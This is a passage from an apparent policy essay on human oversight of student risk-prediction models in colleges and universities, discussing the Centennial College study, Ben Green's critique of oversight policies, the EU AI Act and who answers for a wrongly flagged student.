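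Guidance for British further education is more modest. According to FE News, Jisc and the Association of Colleges recommend that learners and staff have a clear way to challenge an output that they believe has unfairly disadvantaged them. This wording does not clearly cover a tutor who thinks a flag misrepresents her student, since she is not the one at a disadvantage.

### Who could act at Centennial College

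Even when a public institution builds its own model, it may be unclear which department has authority over it. In their study of Centennial College, McConvey and Guha found no clear owner of the data and no set process for reviewing the model for bias. A director on the advising side trusted the data team to check for bias, saying, "If there's something wrong with the algorithm, we can't do anything without them." But the data scientist also had little control over the algorithm.

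The definition of "at risk" also left advisers unable to use some remedies. In the latest version, it meant the bottom quarter of students by predicted chance of graduating, so a quarter would be labelled at risk even in a year when nearly everyone was doing well. The college controls which programmes it offers and when they start, two of the leading factors in new applicants' scores, yet the scores prompted action only on individual students. An adviser could phone someone who had applied for a winter start, but if she asked the model's owners whether the winter start was the problem, she could not expect it to be anyone's job to answer.

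McConvey and Guha argue that this moved power from the academic side to the business division, which held the data and could define success. They describe a cycle in which financial pressure leads to more algorithms, which need more data and strengthen those who control it. The interviews support the claim about financial pressure well, since executives spoke openly about revenue and even about selling a model. The evidence about what advisers could not do is weaker, because the listed participants include three professors and one adviser, and much of it comes from managers and analysts. Centennial is a college, and a university with a strong academic senate might resist more.

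### Ben Green's case against human oversight

If staff so often lack knowledge, time or authority, then requiring their oversight could make matters worse. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued this in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after reviewing 41 such policies. His argument has four steps:

1. These policies assume that people can catch and correct an algorithm's errors.
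2. The evidence shows that people mostly cannot do so reliably.
3. Promising oversight therefore makes flawed systems seem acceptable without making them safe.
4. When a system does harm, blame tends to fall on the person at the end of the process and not on those who chose it.

Green concludes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject that justification.

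Whether people in a university can catch a model's errors depends on the kind of error. A tutor with 25 students could not find the unequal false-alarm rates in the audit example, however careful she was. Green is plainly right about faults of that kind, but his claim is weaker for a single wrong flag when the tutor has a pile of worksheets that were not in the model's data. The child-welfare workers described earlier caught some faulty scores in this way, although the average result in later research on people working with AI is mostly discouraging. The Open University's tutors seldom deferred to the predictions, and many ignored them. Ignoring predictions is no better than deferring to them as a form of oversight, but it does less to spread a model's mistakes.

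Some evidence from Centennial suggests that a human role can be used to excuse a weak model. The data scientist conceded that accuracy was not very high at first, but said that the college could still use the model "just to choose which students need more help". Because the college also rationed that help, "just" understated how much the choice mattered. The college might still have accepted the model without an adviser between it and the students, since the executives' interest in savings and revenue looks like a sufficient motive on its own.

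The step about blame has the least support. Green took his examples from government, and no published study appears to have examined whether universities punish lecturers for following or rejecting a prediction. Centennial had nearly the opposite problem, because responsibility was spread so widely that no one in particular could be blamed. Counting unanswered alerts would create the incentive Green describes, but it is not known how many universities do this.

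A natural reply is that these faults come from bad oversight. An institution can validate a model first, publish its errors to staff, and give them the time and authority to disagree. Tutors can then focus on unusual students, whom they are good at judging, and leave the error rates to people with 400 results. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, combining tests with competent overseers. It also partly prevents what Green fears, because adding a human does not lower a system's risk classification. The 2026 EU regulation makes auditing a little easier by allowing deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must delete the data afterwards, and the regulation does not oblige them to look for bias.

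This reply concedes a good deal to Green, who also wants institutions to do the work before staff are asked to. They disagree about what to do when the evidence is missing, as it nearly always is for universities. Green would hold the system back. That seems right for a score that steers students out of a degree, but too strict for a flag that leads to an email, where a mistake does little harm and tutors could practise on last year's students to show whether their judgement adds anything. A college that cannot show that its advisers catch wrong scores should not rely on them as the safeguard. Nobody has to produce such evidence for the support flags that fall outside Annex III, so whether staff have real authority over those flags depends on the university's goodwill.

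### Answering for a wrong decision

Responsibility is easier to assign by asking who had both the information and the power to prevent a mistake:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Zeros for paper work raised Hana's score, and her tutor never saw the worksheets | Whoever maintains the data, if someone had reported the change to paper |
| The tutor had the worksheets and was free to dismiss the flag, but told Hana to drop the course | The tutor |
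| A struggling student had no flag, and tutors were told to work only from the list | The managers who set the threshold and the instruction |
| The vendor knew that its model overestimated risk for part-time students and kept quiet | The vendor |

In most of these cases, the institution is likely to be legally responsible. The university, rather than the lecturer, is normally the deployer under the AI Act and the controller of the data under the GDPR, so a student with a complaint should not have to work out which tutor did what. The university could still discipline the tutor under her employment contract. It would have a fair case for doing so in the second row of the table, but in the third it would be punishing her for following its own instruction.

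A ticked box saying that a tutor has reviewed a flag is weak evidence of oversight if she had seven seconds to review it, didn't know the system's error rates and wasn't allowed to disagree. A university may keep such ticks as proof of oversight, but under these conditions they show only that the tutor was present.
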